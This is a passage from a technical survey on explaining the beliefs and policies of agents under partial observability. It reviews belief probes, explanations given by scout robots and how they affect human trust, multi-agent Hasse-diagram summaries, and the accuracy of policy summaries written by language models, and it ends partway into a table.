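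Evidence of the held belief has to come from what the agent does with it. In this example, the Q-value of opening the right-hand door is $Q = 10p - 500(1-p)$, so

$$p = \frac{Q + 500}{510}$$

and a Q-value of 7.1 implies a belief of 0.994. This calculation assumes that the agent has learned the rewards correctly. An agent that held the correct belief of 0.97 but had learned a penalty of about 85 would give the same Q-value. The left-hand door would tell the two apart, since its Q-value would be about −497 for the first agent and −82 for the second. Unfortunately, the Q-values of such bad actions are often the least accurate.

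Trained agents do hold wrong beliefs. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) examines cases where embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated space, ignored an observation and kept an incorrect belief. When the researchers corrected the belief by hand, success rates rose markedly, including for agents trained by reinforcement learning. These agents could choose well once they had the right belief. A summary that showed the correct belief instead of the agents' own would have hidden why they failed.

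### Training agents to show their estimates

A designer can also build an agent to produce a readable estimate from the start. In *End-to-End Policy Gradient Method for POMDPs and Explainable Agents*, Nishimori, Koyamada and Ishii (2023) limited the agent's memory to a few discrete states, ten for the tiger problem, and trained it together with the policy. The action depends directly on the memory state and the current observation, so the states in the graph they drew directly affect what the agent does.

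Nishimori and colleagues read the graph as showing that the agent opens the opposite door after hearing the tiger on one side two or more times in a row. This differs slightly from the best policy. After one growl from the left and two from the right, the agent has heard two in a row, but the right leads by only one growl, and the probability that the tiger is there is 0.85. A user would have to trace that sequence through the graph to find out what the agent does. Nishimori and colleagues compared their agent's reward with that of a memoryless agent and of an agent whose discrete memory was trained with an older method. They did not compare it with that of an ordinary recurrent network, so it is unknown how much reward, if any, the agent loses by being restricted to discrete memory.

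*Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) keeps the memory continuous but has the network output an estimate and a measure of its uncertainty. The policy reads only these two outputs, not the raw memory, so its actions depend on them. That doesn't guarantee that the outputs are accurate, or even that the second one measures uncertainty.

Other designs produce the readable estimate alongside the policy. In *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, Nasir, James and colleagues (2026) trained agents to output five short lines of text at every step, giving their position, goal, current subgoal, latest progress and inventory. The agents saw only a small window of a grid and were never told the goal. Across 60 tasks, producing the text did not reduce performance overall. Agents trained with it did better than agents trained without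 it on all 15 tasks of medium difficulty and on 40% of the hard ones, while both kinds solved the easy tasks and failed the hardest.

"Policy Summaries for Agents in Partially Observable and Continuous State Spaces" describes the text as an account of what the agent believes, but does not test this. The policy doesn't read the text, so the agent would act the same way if someone deleted the part that writes it. Four of the five lines also learn from the simulator's true records, so training rewards them for being right about the world, regardless of what the agent acts on. The progress line instead learns from the agent's own estimates of future reward. Users would probably most want to read about the agent's goals, but on one medium task, agents trained on the goal and subgoal lines alone did much worse than those trained on position and progress.

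Allchin also measured how reward changed when agents had to predict the true hidden state during training. The tasks were counters of different sizes, and reward is given as a share of the best achievable. The extra task made almost no difference for counters with two or three states (−0.01 and +0.03), but added between 0.25 and 0.43 for those with five to eleven. Predicting the current symbol instead did not help on two simple problems and sometimes lowered the reward. The table of edits suggests that training an agent to predict the state can also make it rely on that state more. Nasir and colleagues could run the same test by editing the activations behind a line of text and checking whether the agent acts differently.

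### From a probe's output to a summary

A probe produces a list of probabilities at every step, which must be reduced to a few that a person can take in. Reporting only the average state can be misleading. In a task from *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026), the hidden state is a whole number from 1 to 50, and the first observation reveals whether it is odd or even. If 23 and 25 are equally likely, the average is 24, which the first observation has ruled out. Even late in the task, when the belief is concentrated on few numbers, rounding the average gives an impossible answer on about a fifth of steps.

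Epistemic features avoid this problem because each is the probability of one plain statement. Researchers could train probes to predict these probabilities, but they would have to choose the statements in advance, and the summary would leave out anything they hadn't thought of. In large environments, where exact beliefs are intractable, a simulator can provide the true state for training instead, as it did for Nasir and colleagues.

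Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a probe is good enough for a summary. In the original tiger problem, the agent listens when its belief about the tiger's location is 0.85 and opens a door when it is 0.97, so an error of 0.1 can make a sensible action look like a mistake. An average can also hide errors at rare but vital moments, as in the Flappy Bird example. A designer should therefore check the probe's errors separately at the moments the summary shows and near the points where the agent changes its action.

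The summary also has to make clear whose belief it reports. For the agent with the worn microphone, a caption could read "two growls make the left 97% likely, but the agent acts as if it were 99%". Such a caption would need testing with users, who might not understand it and just remember the larger number. Lambrechts and colleagues, Shai and colleagues, Allchin, and Nasir and colleagues evaluated networks without showing users the decoded states or beliefs.

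## Search and reconnaissance robots explained to people

Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, showed people the belief of a robot they were working with and measured whether they made better decisions. Participants searched a simulated town with a scout robot, covering eight buildings per mission. The robot scanned each building with a chemical sensor, a camera and a microphone, then declared it safe or dangerous. The participant decided whether to put on protective gear before going in. The gear took 30 seconds to put on and another 30 to take off, but anyone who entered a dangerous building without it died, and the team had to search the whole town again.

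### A scout that states its confidence

The robot used a POMDP to choose its declarations, weighing the participant's health against lost time. Wang and colleagues wrote sentence templates for each part of the POMDP, and the robot filled in the details. If its belief that the doctor's office was safe was 0.67, it could say it was 67% confident, or warn of a 33% chance of injury without gear. Other templates covered its latest sensor readings, how often a sensor missed something, and the costs and benefits of the gear. Each sentence explains one decision, so none is a policy summary, but over three missions a participant could learn when to follow the robot's advice.

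The researchers recruited 220 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and analysed data from 202. Each person worked with one robot throughout. The reliable robot was always right, while the unreliable one had a camera that failed to detect gunmen, so it sometimes declared a dangerous building safe. Some robots gave no explanation, while others also reported readings from two sensors (chemical sensor and camera), readings from all three, or their confidence.

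The figures below for the reliable robot come from *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016), a companion paper that appears to cover many of the same participants. The trust rating measures trust in the robot's ability, and both ratings run from 1 to 7.

| Robot | Explanation | Correct decisions | Successful missions | Trust | Felt understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
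| Unreliable | none | 71.9% | 52.2% | 4.31 | 3.66 |
| Unreliable | two sensors | 74.0% | 43.0% | 4.28 | 4.46 |
| Unreliable | three sensors | 87.0% | 93.7% | 6.07 | 5.71 |
| Unreliable | confidence | 91.9% | 97.0% | 6.15 | 5.51 |
| Reliable | none | 93.4% | 77.4% | 6.39 | 5.82 |
| Reliable | three sensors | 93.0% | 91.7% | 6.57 | 6.27 |
| Reliable | confidence | 87.8% | 94.7% | 6.18 | 5.53 |

With the unreliable robot, explanations that gave three sensor readings or a confidence level significantly improved all four measures, and the two kinds did about equally well. With the reliable robot, none of the explanations significantly changed any of the measures.

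The unreliable robot was wrong about 16.7% of the time, so a person who always followed it would have been right about 83% of the time. People who got no explanations did worse than that. People who saw the robot's confidence did better, evidently because they had learned when to overrule it. Seeing two sensor readings didn't help, because someone who doubts the camera still can't tell whether there are gunmen inside when it shows none. The microphone provides another way to check for gunmen.

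A confidence level combines the camera and microphone readings into one number. Suppose half of all buildings contain gunmen and, in the robot's model, the camera misses them 5% of the time and never raises a false alarm. The microphone picks up hostile talk in 80% of buildings with gunmen and 10% of the others. If the camera reports nothing and the microphone picks up no hostile talk, the robot is 99% confident that the building is safe. If the microphone does pick up hostile talk, its confidence falls to 71%.

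If the camera were completely broken, both numbers would be wrong because its report would carry no information. After hostile talk, the building would then be safe only 11% of the time. Like the agent with the worn microphone in the tiger problem, the robot reports its own belief, which differs from the correct one. Even without taking "71%" literally, a person can still benefit from noticing that the robot tends to be wrong when its confidence is low.

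People were less discerning in their ratings than in their decisions. They rated the unreliable robot's ability at 6.15 when it stated its confidence, almost the same as the 6.18 that others gave the reliable robot. They also felt they understood the reliable robot fairly well even when it explained nothing. Both ratings may mostly reflect how well the missions went.

The design has two weaknesses. Wang and colleagues added the three-sensor and confidence versions in a second round, after two readings had failed to help, so they compared people recruited at different times. Also, all 18 people excluded for incomplete data had worked with robots that gave explanations. The companion paper lists only 37 of the 50 people assigned to the two groups that did well with the unreliable robot. Some of the missing people may have quit because they were failing. But even if all 13 had failed every mission,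 these groups would have succeeded in about 71% of missions, well above the 52% without explanations.

### Better decisions without better understanding

The 2016 experiment measured understanding only by asking people whether they understood the robot. *Is It My looks?* (Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, 2018) also tested participants by having them name, after each mission, the parts of the robot that needed repair. The 61 participants came from a military school, and each completed eight missions of 15 buildings. The robot was wrong about three buildings in every mission. During half of the missions it stated its confidence, and during the rest it gave no explanation.

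| Measure | No explanation | Confidence stated |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 69% | 85.1% |
| Decisions that followed the robot | 89.3% | 78.9% |
| Trust (1–7) | 2.99 | 5.07 |
| Felt understanding (1–7) | 2.75 | 3.65 |
| Score on the repair test (0–1) | 0.414 | 0.275 |

All five differences were significant. The robot's assessments were correct at 12 buildings and wrong at three, so the top two rows also show which advice people followed. When the robot didn't state its confidence, people followed nearly all of its wrong assessments and about 87% of its correct ones. When it did, they followed about a third of the wrong ones and 90% of the correct ones.

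But people who saw the robot's confidence were worse at finding the fault, even though they felt they understood the robot better. Wang and colleagues suggest that these people relied on the stated number and stopped asking where it came from, whereas people without explanations had to work out for themselves what was wrong. This would be a problem for a technician who has to repair the robot, though perhaps not for a soldier who has to enter the next building. The experiment didn't include a robot that reported its sensor readings, which might have helped with both tasks.

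The researchers also made half of the robots look like dogs and had some robots acknowledge each mistake and promise to learn from it. Neither change had a significant overall effect on decisions, trust or the repair test.

### A path drawn by the user

While confidence levels explain a robot's decisions one at a time, *Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies* (Kraske, Laouar and Sunberg, 2024) explains a whole search by comparing it with one the user proposes. In its example, a robot searches a grid for a missing person. It earns smaller rewards for visiting cells the user has marked as interesting, and it must keep enough battery to get home. A user puzzled by the robot's route draws another. The program turns the drawing into a fixed list of moves and calculates what the robot's policy and the user's path would each achieve, averaged over all the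 places the person might be.

The calculation uses "feature expectations". A feature is an outcome that matters, such as finding the person or visiting a marked cell. For a policy $\pi$ that starts from belief $b_0$,

$$\mu^{\pi}(b_0) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\,\phi(b_t,a_t)\Big], \qquad V^{\pi}(b_0) = \alpha \cdot \mu^{\pi}(b_0)$$

where $\phi(b_t,a_t)$ gives the probability of each feature at step $t$ under the belief at that moment, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $\alpha$ contains the reward for each feature, and $V$ is the total expected reward. A comparison of two totals would show only that one policy is better. The separate entries of $\mu$ also show what it is better at.

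In the first case, finding the person is worth 500 and visiting the one marked cell is worth 3. The robot finds the person in a far corner without visiting the marked cell. The user, who now knows where the person was, asks why the robot didn't go straight up to the marked cell and then across to that corner. In this run, the user's path would have earned 334, while the robot earned 270. The result is very different when averaged over every possible location of the person.

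| | Marked cell | Person found | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's policy | 0.036 | 0.731 | 366 |
| User's path | 0.684 | 0.296 | 150 |

The last column multiplies each feature by its reward. Kraske and colleagues suggest telling the user that the policy finds the target about twice as often, almost never visits the marked cell, and does better overall because the target is worth much more. They wrote this explanation themselves and left automatic translation to future work.

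Discounting makes the table's entries lower than the actual probabilities. A hand calculation with a five-by-five grid and a discount factor of 0.95 reproduces the figures for the user's path. The path crosses nine of the 25 cells, so it finds the person 36% of the time. It reaches the marked cell 84% of the time, because the search ends earlier if the person is in one of the four cells before it. The table gives 0.296 and 0.684 because later events count for less. The robot finds the person at least 73% of the time, but the discounted figure doesn't show the exact rate. A summary for users should give the undiscounted percentages, and perhaps the average search time separately.

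In the second case, the user asks why the robot never went to the most valuable marked cell. The expectation for that cell is zero under both the policy and the user's path. The cell is eight moves from the start, so a return trip would take 16 units of battery, but the robot has only 12. The two zeros don't include this reason, so Kraske and colleagues had to add it from what they knew about the battery.

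They also acknowledge that people don't plan in the way the method assumes. The user's path is a fixed list of moves, whereas the robot can sense the person from a neighbouring cell and change course, as a human searcher would. Part of the gap between 366 and 150 therefore arises because the user's plan can't change in response to what is sensed, and a user might reasonably reject the comparison as unfair.

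*Explanation through Reward Model Reconciliation using POMDP Tree Search* (Kraske, Saksena and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for estimating how a user's priorities differ from a program's, based on the action the user would have preferred. In the paper's example, a program sends both repair workers to one site, but the user would rather send one elsewhere. The method looks for the smallest change in priorities that would justify the user's choice, and estimates that the user gives the first site about 70% of the weight the program gives it. Many other priorities would justify the same choice, so the estimate can be wrong. Neither paper tested its explanations on people, and it is unknown whether they improve anyone's predictions, decisions or opinion of the robot.

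### From separate records to one diagram

A team of robots adds another difficulty if each robot sees only its own surroundings. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, summarise the policies of such teams, in which each robot has its own policy. No central program controls the team, and the robots share no clock. Each robot's record shows the order in which it completed its tasks, but not when other robots completed theirs. Robots that complete a task together do so at the same moment, so a shared task links their records.

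The method combines these records into a Hasse diagram, a drawing of a partial order, in which only some pairs of events have a known order. It builds the diagram in four steps.

1. Draw an empty starting node.
2. Go through each robot's record and give every new task a node labelled with that robot. If the task already has a node, add the robot's label to it.
3. Draw an arrow from the starting node to the robot's first task, and from each of its tasks to its next one.
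4. Delete any arrow between two nodes if a longer route also connects them.

An example mission has three robots and three tasks. Robot 1 puts out a fire. Robot 2 clears an obstacle, then rescues a victim together with Robot 3.

| Robot | Record |
|---|---|
| 1 | fire |
| 2 | obstacle, victim |
| 3 | victim |

Robot 1's record gives an arrow from the start to the fire. Robot 2's gives an arrow from the start to the obstacle and another from the obstacle to the victim. Robot 3's record adds that robot's label to the victim's node and gives an arrow from the start to the victim. The last step deletes that arrow, because the route through the obstacle already shows that the victim comes after the start.

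The finished diagram has two branches, one with the fire and the other with the obstacle followed by the victim. The arrow from the obstacle to the victim rules out three of the six possible orders for these tasks. In the other three, the fire comes first, second or last.

Boggess and colleagues prove that their diagrams are "correct" and "complete". A diagram is correct if, along any route through it, each robot's tasks appear in the order the robot did them. It is complete if, for each robot, some route contains its whole sequence of tasks. In the example, the route through the obstacle and the victim contains everything Robots 2 and 3 did, and the other route contains everything Robot 1 did. The proof is short because the arrows come directly from the records and the last step deletes only arrows that a longer route can replace.

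Both guarantees apply to a single episode (one run of the mission). A correct and complete diagram may describe a run that never happens again, and it doesn't show why the robots acted as they did. The construction also seems to require that each task happen only once. If a robot cleared an obstacle, rescued the victim and then cleared the same obstacle again, the diagram would contain a loop and couldn't show which task came first.

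### How an unknown order becomes "may"

The same diagrams help answer questions in words. Suppose a user asks when Robots 2 and 3 rescue the victim. The program looks for nodes that no chain of arrows connects to the rescue node in either direction. Here the only such node is the fire, so the program marks "fire put out" as uncertain. It then lists which conditions hold at each node, treating uncertain ones as true so that it doesn't overlook a possible requirement. It uses the Quine-McCluskey algorithm, a standard method for shortening logical formulas, to find a short formula that separates the rescue from the other nodes. A sentence template then puts the formula into words, using "must" for conditions that are certain and "may" for those that are uncertain.

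In the example, the answer would be that Robot 2 must rescue the victim, Robot 3 must rescue the victim, the obstacle must be removed, and the fire may need to be put out. The first two conditions only repeat the question, and the last two are useful but easy to misread.

"Must" here means only that one task came before another in the records, not that the order was required. Robot 2 may have cleared the obstacle first because the obstacle was closer, and the rescue might have been possible with it still in place. If Robot 2 takes the closer task first in every simulated episode, simulating more episodes won't correct the wording.

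"May need to be put out" sounds as if the fire sometimes blocks the rescue. The program has found only that the records don't show which came first. The fire could be at the other end of the building and have nothing to do with the victim.

The program answers two other kinds of question in a similar way. If the user asks what happens after the robots clear the obstacle, it lists the rescue as certain and the fire as possible. If the user asks why Robots 2 and 3 don't rescue the victim when they have cleared only the obstacle, it compares that situation with episodes where the rescue succeeded and answers that the fire may need to be put out first. For questions about when and why, a domain expert chooses which conditions the program considers, much as an expert does for the rules stated in terms of an agent's beliefs.

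### Up to 19 tasks and nine robots

Boggess and colleagues tried the method on four simulated grid worlds. The robots rescue victims and fight fires, gather food, deliver goods in a warehouse, or stand on pressure plates that open doors for one another. They see four cells in each direction in the pressure-plate world and one cell in the others. The baseline for summaries was a version of *CAPS* that draws a separate graph for each robot from 100 episodes and places the graphs side by side. The table gives the results for the largest team in each world. The last two columns show the number of conditions in answers to "when" questions.

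| World | Robots | Tasks | Nodes in one diagram | Nodes in baseline graphs | Conditions (certain / uncertain) | Conditions in baseline answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 9 | 7 | 8 | 534 | 9 / 2 | 54 |
| Food gathering | 9 | 9 | 10 | 723 | 13 / 11 | 104 |
| Warehouse | 4 | 19 | 20 | 1,274 | 0 / 153 | 267 |
| Pressure plates | 7 | 6 | 7 | 265 | 8 / 3 | 20 |

The program processed 100 episodes in under a second in each world. Differences in size were similar when the robots trained independently instead of sharing information during training, although the researchers had to use smaller teams in two of the worlds.

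Comparing the sizes of the diagrams and the baseline graphs is uneven. The diagrams look far smaller, but each covers only one episode, while the baseline graphs cover all 100. A diagram always has one more node than the number of tasks. In search and rescue, each of the 100 episodes produced a different diagram, and together these diagrams have 800 nodes, more than the baseline's 534.

This variety also makes it hard to choose a diagram to show. Boggess and colleagues suggest a representative one, such as the most frequent, but in the largest search-and-rescue team no diagram occurred twice. They point out that the 100 diagrams had only six different numbers of arrows. But diagrams with the same number of arrows can assign different robots to every task and order the tasks differently, so they can represent different strategies.

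The warehouse shows how the text can fail. Four robots mostly worked separately, so few shared tasks linked their records. The answer to a "when" question contained 153 uncertain conditions and no certain ones, which made it unusable, though it may accurately describe what the records leave uncertain.

### What the participants could answer

The researchers then ran two user studies, recruiting through university mailing lists. In the first, 20 people answered six questions with the new summaries and six with the baseline graphs. The questions asked whether certain robots could complete a task, which robots were most likely to do so, and whether one task always had to come before another. On average, participants answered 4.25 questions correctly (71%) with the new summaries and 3.1 (52%) with the baseline, a significant difference. Response times were similar, though some questions, such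 as those about likelihood, took less time with the new summaries.

Participants saw the three most frequent plans with their likelihoods, each converted from a Hasse diagram into a table of robots and tasks with a list of ordering rules. The baseline was a set of flowcharts. As in the user study of *CAPS*, the better summary differed from the baseline in both content and form, so it isn't clear which helped. Participants could also look up many of the answers in the table and rules. The study therefore shows that they could find facts about a team more reliably, which is useful to a supervisor, but not that they could predict what the robots would do in a new situation.

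Participants did better with the new summaries but did not clearly prefer them. After learning how many questions they got right, they rated both kinds of summary on seven qualities, including understanding, satisfaction and trust. Only the ratings for completeness differed significantly (p ≤ 0.04), and one result at that level among seven tests could easily be chance.

The second study tested the answers to "when", "why not" and "what" questions. Its 21 participants answered two questions of each kind with each method, all about a search-and-rescue mission with four robots and four tasks. They did significantly better with the new explanations on all three kinds of question. The average gain was 2.2 to 3.0 times the standard deviation of individual gains, so most participants must have improved. They also rated the new explanations higher on all seven qualities, and the additional "may"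 statements didn't slow them down.

These gains are very large, partly because of the test's design. In one question, people had to use the explanation to select every task that could occur after a robot had checked the stairs. The new explanation listed two tasks that would follow and one that might. The baseline listed only tasks that were certain to follow, so even a careful reader would miss any that were merely possible. The result confirms that people can use "may" statements when they have them, but it provides little evidence about whether those statements describe the robots accurately.

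The "why not" questions come closer to testing prediction. People saw a map on which a robot had failed at a task, read the explanation, and then judged whether the robot would succeed on a second map, answering "yes", "no" or "maybe". They had to apply the explanation to a situation it didn't describe, and the gain was largest on these questions. Neither study asked participants to direct a rescue or allocate robots, so there is no evidence yet that these explanations lead to better decisions of the kind Wang and colleagues measured.

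### Uncertain robots and incomplete records

The reconnaissance robot's reported 71% confidence describes its own belief about a building. In the text about the rescue team, "may" indicates a gap in the records that an observer uses to reconstruct the mission, and doesn't mean that any robot was unsure of anything.

Reducing the two kinds of uncertainty would require different equipment. With a shared clock, the rescue robots' records would show whether the fire or the rescue came first, which would remove the "may" for that episode, but each robot would know no more about the fire than before. Better sensors without a shared clock would give the robots more information about their surroundings but leave the order of events just as unclear.

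The rescue robots may have no belief about the fire. Boggess and colleagues define each policy as a function of what the robot observes locally, so Robot 2 need not represent a distant fire at all.

When the robot chose its route in the search for the missing person, it was uncertain where the person was. The user, who now knows the person was in the far corner, asks why the robot didn't go straight there. Averaging over all possible locations lets the user judge the route by what the robot believed at the time.

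The statement that the fire "may need to be put out" would be clearer as "the robots also put out the fire, but their records don't show whether they did so before the rescue". A rescue coordinator could misread the original wording in two ways. They might think the robots sometimes need the fire out before they can reach the victim, and send help to the fire. Or they might think Robot 2 is unsure whether the fire is out, and tell it. The coordinator should do neither, and should check the times if anyone has them. Neither user study asked participants which of these meanings they understood.

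## Summaries written by language models

The answers about the rescue robots came from sentence templates, so they could describe only what the templates allowed. A language model can describe patterns that nobody anticipated, but it may also describe patterns that aren't there. *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) tested SySLLM, a method in which a language model reads a log of an agent's runs and summarizes the agent's policy.

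### From runs to text

For an agent in a grid world, SySLLM works as follows.

1. Run the trained agent for 50 episodes.
2. At each step, use a "captioner" to put the agent's observation and action into words. Here the captioner was a set of fixed rules that listed the visible objects and their distance in tiles.
3. Log both captions with the episode number, the step number and the reward so far.
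4. Put the log into a prompt that describes the task and lists what to look for, such as recurring patterns and differences between episodes.
5. Have the language model, GPT-4 Turbo, write ten summaries.
6. Convert each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, average the ten lists, and keep the summary that ranks fifth in closeness to the average.

The last step is a compromise between summaries close to the average, which tend to be general, and those far from it, which tend to describe particular situations. This step doesn't check any claim against the log, so a mistake that recurs in most of the ten versions will probably remain.

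If the log is too long for the language model, SySLLM splits it, summarises each part and then summarises the summaries. The researchers needed this for Crafter, a survival game modelled on Minecraft, where they logged five episodes per agent.

### What the experts accepted

Six graduate students with experience training agents served as the experts. They watched a two-minute video of each agent they assessed and wrote their own summaries, following instructions much like the language model's prompt. The researchers then split all the summaries into individual claims. Recall is the share of an expert's claims that SySLLM's summary also contained, and precision is the share of SySLLM's claims that the experts accepted. Partial matches counted as half a match.

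| Agent | Success | Average steps | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock, wide view | 93% | 20 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Unlock, short-sighted | 77% | 44 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Unlock, random | 0% | 70 | – | – |
| Dynamic Obstacles | 100% | 17 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Lava Gap | 100% | 11 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Red-Blue Doors | 88% | 17 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Crossing | 94% | 25 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Crafter, trained | – | 235 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
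| Crafter, random | – | 164 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

Recall and precision both average 0.84. The first version of the paper did not include Crafter, and for the grid worlds alone the averages are 0.81 for recall and 0.82 for precision. Admoni and colleagues conclude that both scores were consistently above 0.8, but five of the sixteen figures for individual agents are below 0.8. Recall also depended on the expert. The summary of the wide-view agent covered half of one expert's claims and 92% of another's.

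The researchers found few invented claims. In their example, the language model said the Crossing agent frequently checked for walls in its path and in adjacent tiles, but all the experts rejected this claim.

The printed summaries contain other errors. A 2025 version of the paper, *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues), prints one full summary of the wide-view agent. The summary refers to 70 episodes, but the log had 50. The prompt gives 70 as the maximum number of steps in an episode, so the model probably confused the two. The summary also describes rewards as often close to the maximum of 1, but the average success earned about 0.78. This figure follows from the agent's average of 0.73 over all episodes, since it earned nothing when it failed.

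The most serious example is the summary of the random agent in Crafter, which picks each action with equal probability. The summary lists "Predictable Behavior" as a trait and reports that the agent often does nothing, although it should choose that action no more often than any other. The model also attributed the agent's crafting failures partly to a poor understanding of the prerequisites. "Predictable" may mean only that the agent always did badly, but a user who took it literally would wrongly expect to be able to predict the agent's moves. The experts accepted 93% of the claims in this summary, the highest share for any agent.

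Precision therefore measures whether a claim looks plausible to someone who has watched two minutes of video. Counting events in the log would be a stricter test. For example, the language model wrote that the wide-view agent turns towards the nearest key or door. The researchers support this with the agent's 93% success rate, but many other strategies could open the door as often. A program could count how many of the agent's turns brought it to face the key or the door.

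### The agent that sees nine cells

Two of the agents in Unlock had the same task of finding a key and opening a locked door in as few steps as possible. One saw 7 × 7 cells and the other saw 3 × 3. The agent with the smaller view succeeded less often and took more steps when it did. Assuming that every failed episode ran for the full 70 steps, its successful episodes took about 37 steps on average, compared with about 17 for the other agent.

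SySLLM's summary of the short-sighted agent seems to identify the cause, but its summary of the wide-view agent is almost the same. The language model wrote that the short-sighted agent's field of vision heavily influenced its decisions and that it reacted only to nearby objects. It also wrote that the wide-view agent's "immediate field of vision" heavily influenced its decisions. It inferred that this agent had a limited range and had to move closer to distant objects to detect them, and suggested a wider view as an improvement. Admoni and colleagues describe the wide-view agent as able to see every cell within 180 degrees in front of it, so its main limitation was that it couldn't see behind itself.

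The prompt explains the resemblance. It included instructions to work out the agent's field of vision and how this affected its decisions, along with a note that the agent might see only part of the grid. A language model given this prompt will probably mention limited sight whatever the log contains, so the summaries are little evidence that SySLLM can detect short-sightedness without a hint.

The log contained enough evidence to distinguish the two agents. A 3 × 3 view can never include an object more than two rows or columns away, while a 7 × 7 view can include one six away. A summary could therefore have distinguished the agents by giving the greatest distance at which each reported an object. To connect view size with failure, it would also have to show that in the failed episodes the agent passed near the key without seeing it. At a 77% success rate, the narrow-view agent would fail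 in about 11 of the 50 logged episodes, which is enough for a first check. The wide-view agent would fail in only three or four.

The summary of the short-sighted agent includes a more specific claim, that the agent follows a right-wall method, moving forward until it meets an obstacle and then turning. Following a wall would make sense for an agent that sees little and can't remember where it has been, and a user could check the claim against a few runs.

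### Preferred, but no more accurate

Admoni and colleagues compared SySLLM with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, the version of HIGHLIGHTS that varies its clips, in a study of the three Unlock agents. They recruited 200 people and analysed the answers of 192. Each person watched two minutes of full episodes by either the wide-view or the short-sighted agent, then rated both kinds of summary of that agent.

Participants rated the text higher than the video on all eight qualities, including clarity, completeness and usefulness, and 75.5% thought it better for understanding the agent's overall behaviour. Several said that they had to work out the agent's reasons from the video, whereas the text explained them. One liked that the text explained why the agent seemed to turn at random corners.

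These ratings don't measure whether the explanations were correct, because participants could compare the text with the episodes they had just watched but not with the policy. Participants had also seen two minutes of play already, so more clips could add little, while a written interpretation was new.

The second task had right and wrong answers. Each participant saw either text or clips and, once for each of the three agents, matched the summary to one of three 20-second videos. Both groups did better than guessing, and their accuracy did not differ significantly for any agent (p = 0.31, 0.41 and 0.39). However, for the short-sighted agent, people who read the text were significantly more confident than those who saw clips. Fluent text may raise confidence without raising accuracy, the reverse of the clips' effect in the Pac-Man study. This would matter when someone relies on the summary.

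Matching is also easier than predicting. A reader who learns that an agent picks up keys and drops them again can recognise the random agent without being able to predict what the other two would do in a new room.

### A log without memory

Admoni and colleagues define the environment as a POMDP but treat the policy as a function of the current observation alone, which they write as

$$\pi : \mathcal{O} \to \Delta(\mathcal{A})$$

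where $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of observations and $\Delta(\mathcal{A})$ the set of probability distributions over actions. This leaves no place for a history or a belief. If it is accurate for the grid agents, the captions can cover everything those agents act on. It can't be accurate for the trained Crafter agent, because the researchers trained it with DreamerV3, a method in which the agent carries a learned memory from step to step. The log contains nothing from that memory.

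In a log of observations and actions from the tiger problem, the agent would open the opposite door after 37% of growls and listen again after 63%. Someone who assumes that the agent's action depends only on its latest observation would mistake this for randomness. SySLLM's prompt encourages this mistake because it includes a question about the randomness of the agent's decisions and an instruction to look at the distribution of the agent's actions.

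A full log does have an advantage over clips: it keeps the steps in order, so a careful reader could find out that the agent waits for a lead of two growls. It would also include the delivery robot's notice about the lift, provided that the captioner mentioned it. But if a long log is split between the notice and the agent's choice of lift, one partial summary may mention the notice and the other a preference for the west lift, and the model that combines them has no information connecting the two.

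SySLLM's log entries have no field for the agent's beliefs. When an agent computes its beliefs, the designer could add them to each entry. For an agent based on a neural network, the designer would need a probe to extract them, and the probe's output might not be what the agent acts on.

### Putting continuous quantities into words

SySLLM's captions lose little when they describe distances in a grid, because those distances are whole numbers of tiles. With continuous quantities, the captioner has to round the numbers or replace them with words, and either choice divides the state space into regions before the language model receives the captions.

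In the earlier example of the car that brakes only at the last safe moment, a captioner might write "fast" above 15 m/s and "close" below 40 metres. At 16 m/s and 35 metres, the caption is "driving fast, obstacle close", and the car keeps going because it needs only about 26 metres to stop. At 25 m/s and 35 metres, the caption is the same, but the car is braking because it needs over 60 metres. The log contains two different actions for the same description, so the language model can only report that the car brakes inconsistently.

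Captions with exact numbers avoid this, but the model then has to find a curve in a very long list of speeds and distances. Fifty one-minute drives at 50 decisions a second would produce 150,000 entries, compared with about 1,000 for the wide-view agent in Unlock. Writing one entry per manoeuvre, such as "braked from 20 m/s, starting 40 metres from the obstacle", would make the list much shorter and keep the relevant numbers.

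These remedies are untested in SySLLM, which was applied only to discrete worlds. The researchers expect agents in more complex settings to need models that turn images into text. Such a model would have to describe only what the agent perceives. A camera above the scene might show the far side of a wall, and a summary based on its pictures would wrongly imply that the agent had that information.

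### Agents that act on a transcript

Some agents are themselves language models. At each step, such an agent usually reads a transcript of everything it has observed and done, often including its own written reasoning. This transcript is the agent's memory. Anyone can read it, but much of it may not affect what the agent does.

Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, looked for the part that an agent needs. They replaced the transcript with a short state $s_t$, which a program updates at each step:

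$$s_t = \phi(s_{t-1}, o_t, a_{t-1})$$

Here $o_t$ is the latest observation, $a_{t-1}$ is the previous action and $\phi$ is an ordinary Python program. The agent is a fixed language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and it receives only this state and its instructions. A program is acceptable if the agent keeps at least 90% of its full-transcript success rate and its input is shorter than with a simple starting program. Among acceptable programs, shorter input is better.

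A language model searches for such programs by changing existing ones or combining two of them. The researchers run the agent with each new program. If the program fails the test, they call the language model again to compare the agent's runs with those of the full-transcript agent and suggest what information is missing. They allow up to three repair attempts. The first program passed in only two of the ten task families, so the model's initial guess about what the agent needed was usually wrong.

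Six families come from ALFWorld, a text-based household, and four from ScienceWorld, a set of simulated experiments. The table gives success on new tasks. In the last method, whenever the transcript gets too long, a language model summarises the older part and leaves the latest turn unchanged.

| Task family | New tasks | Full transcript | State program | Change in input with program | Running summary |
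|---|---|---|---|---|---|
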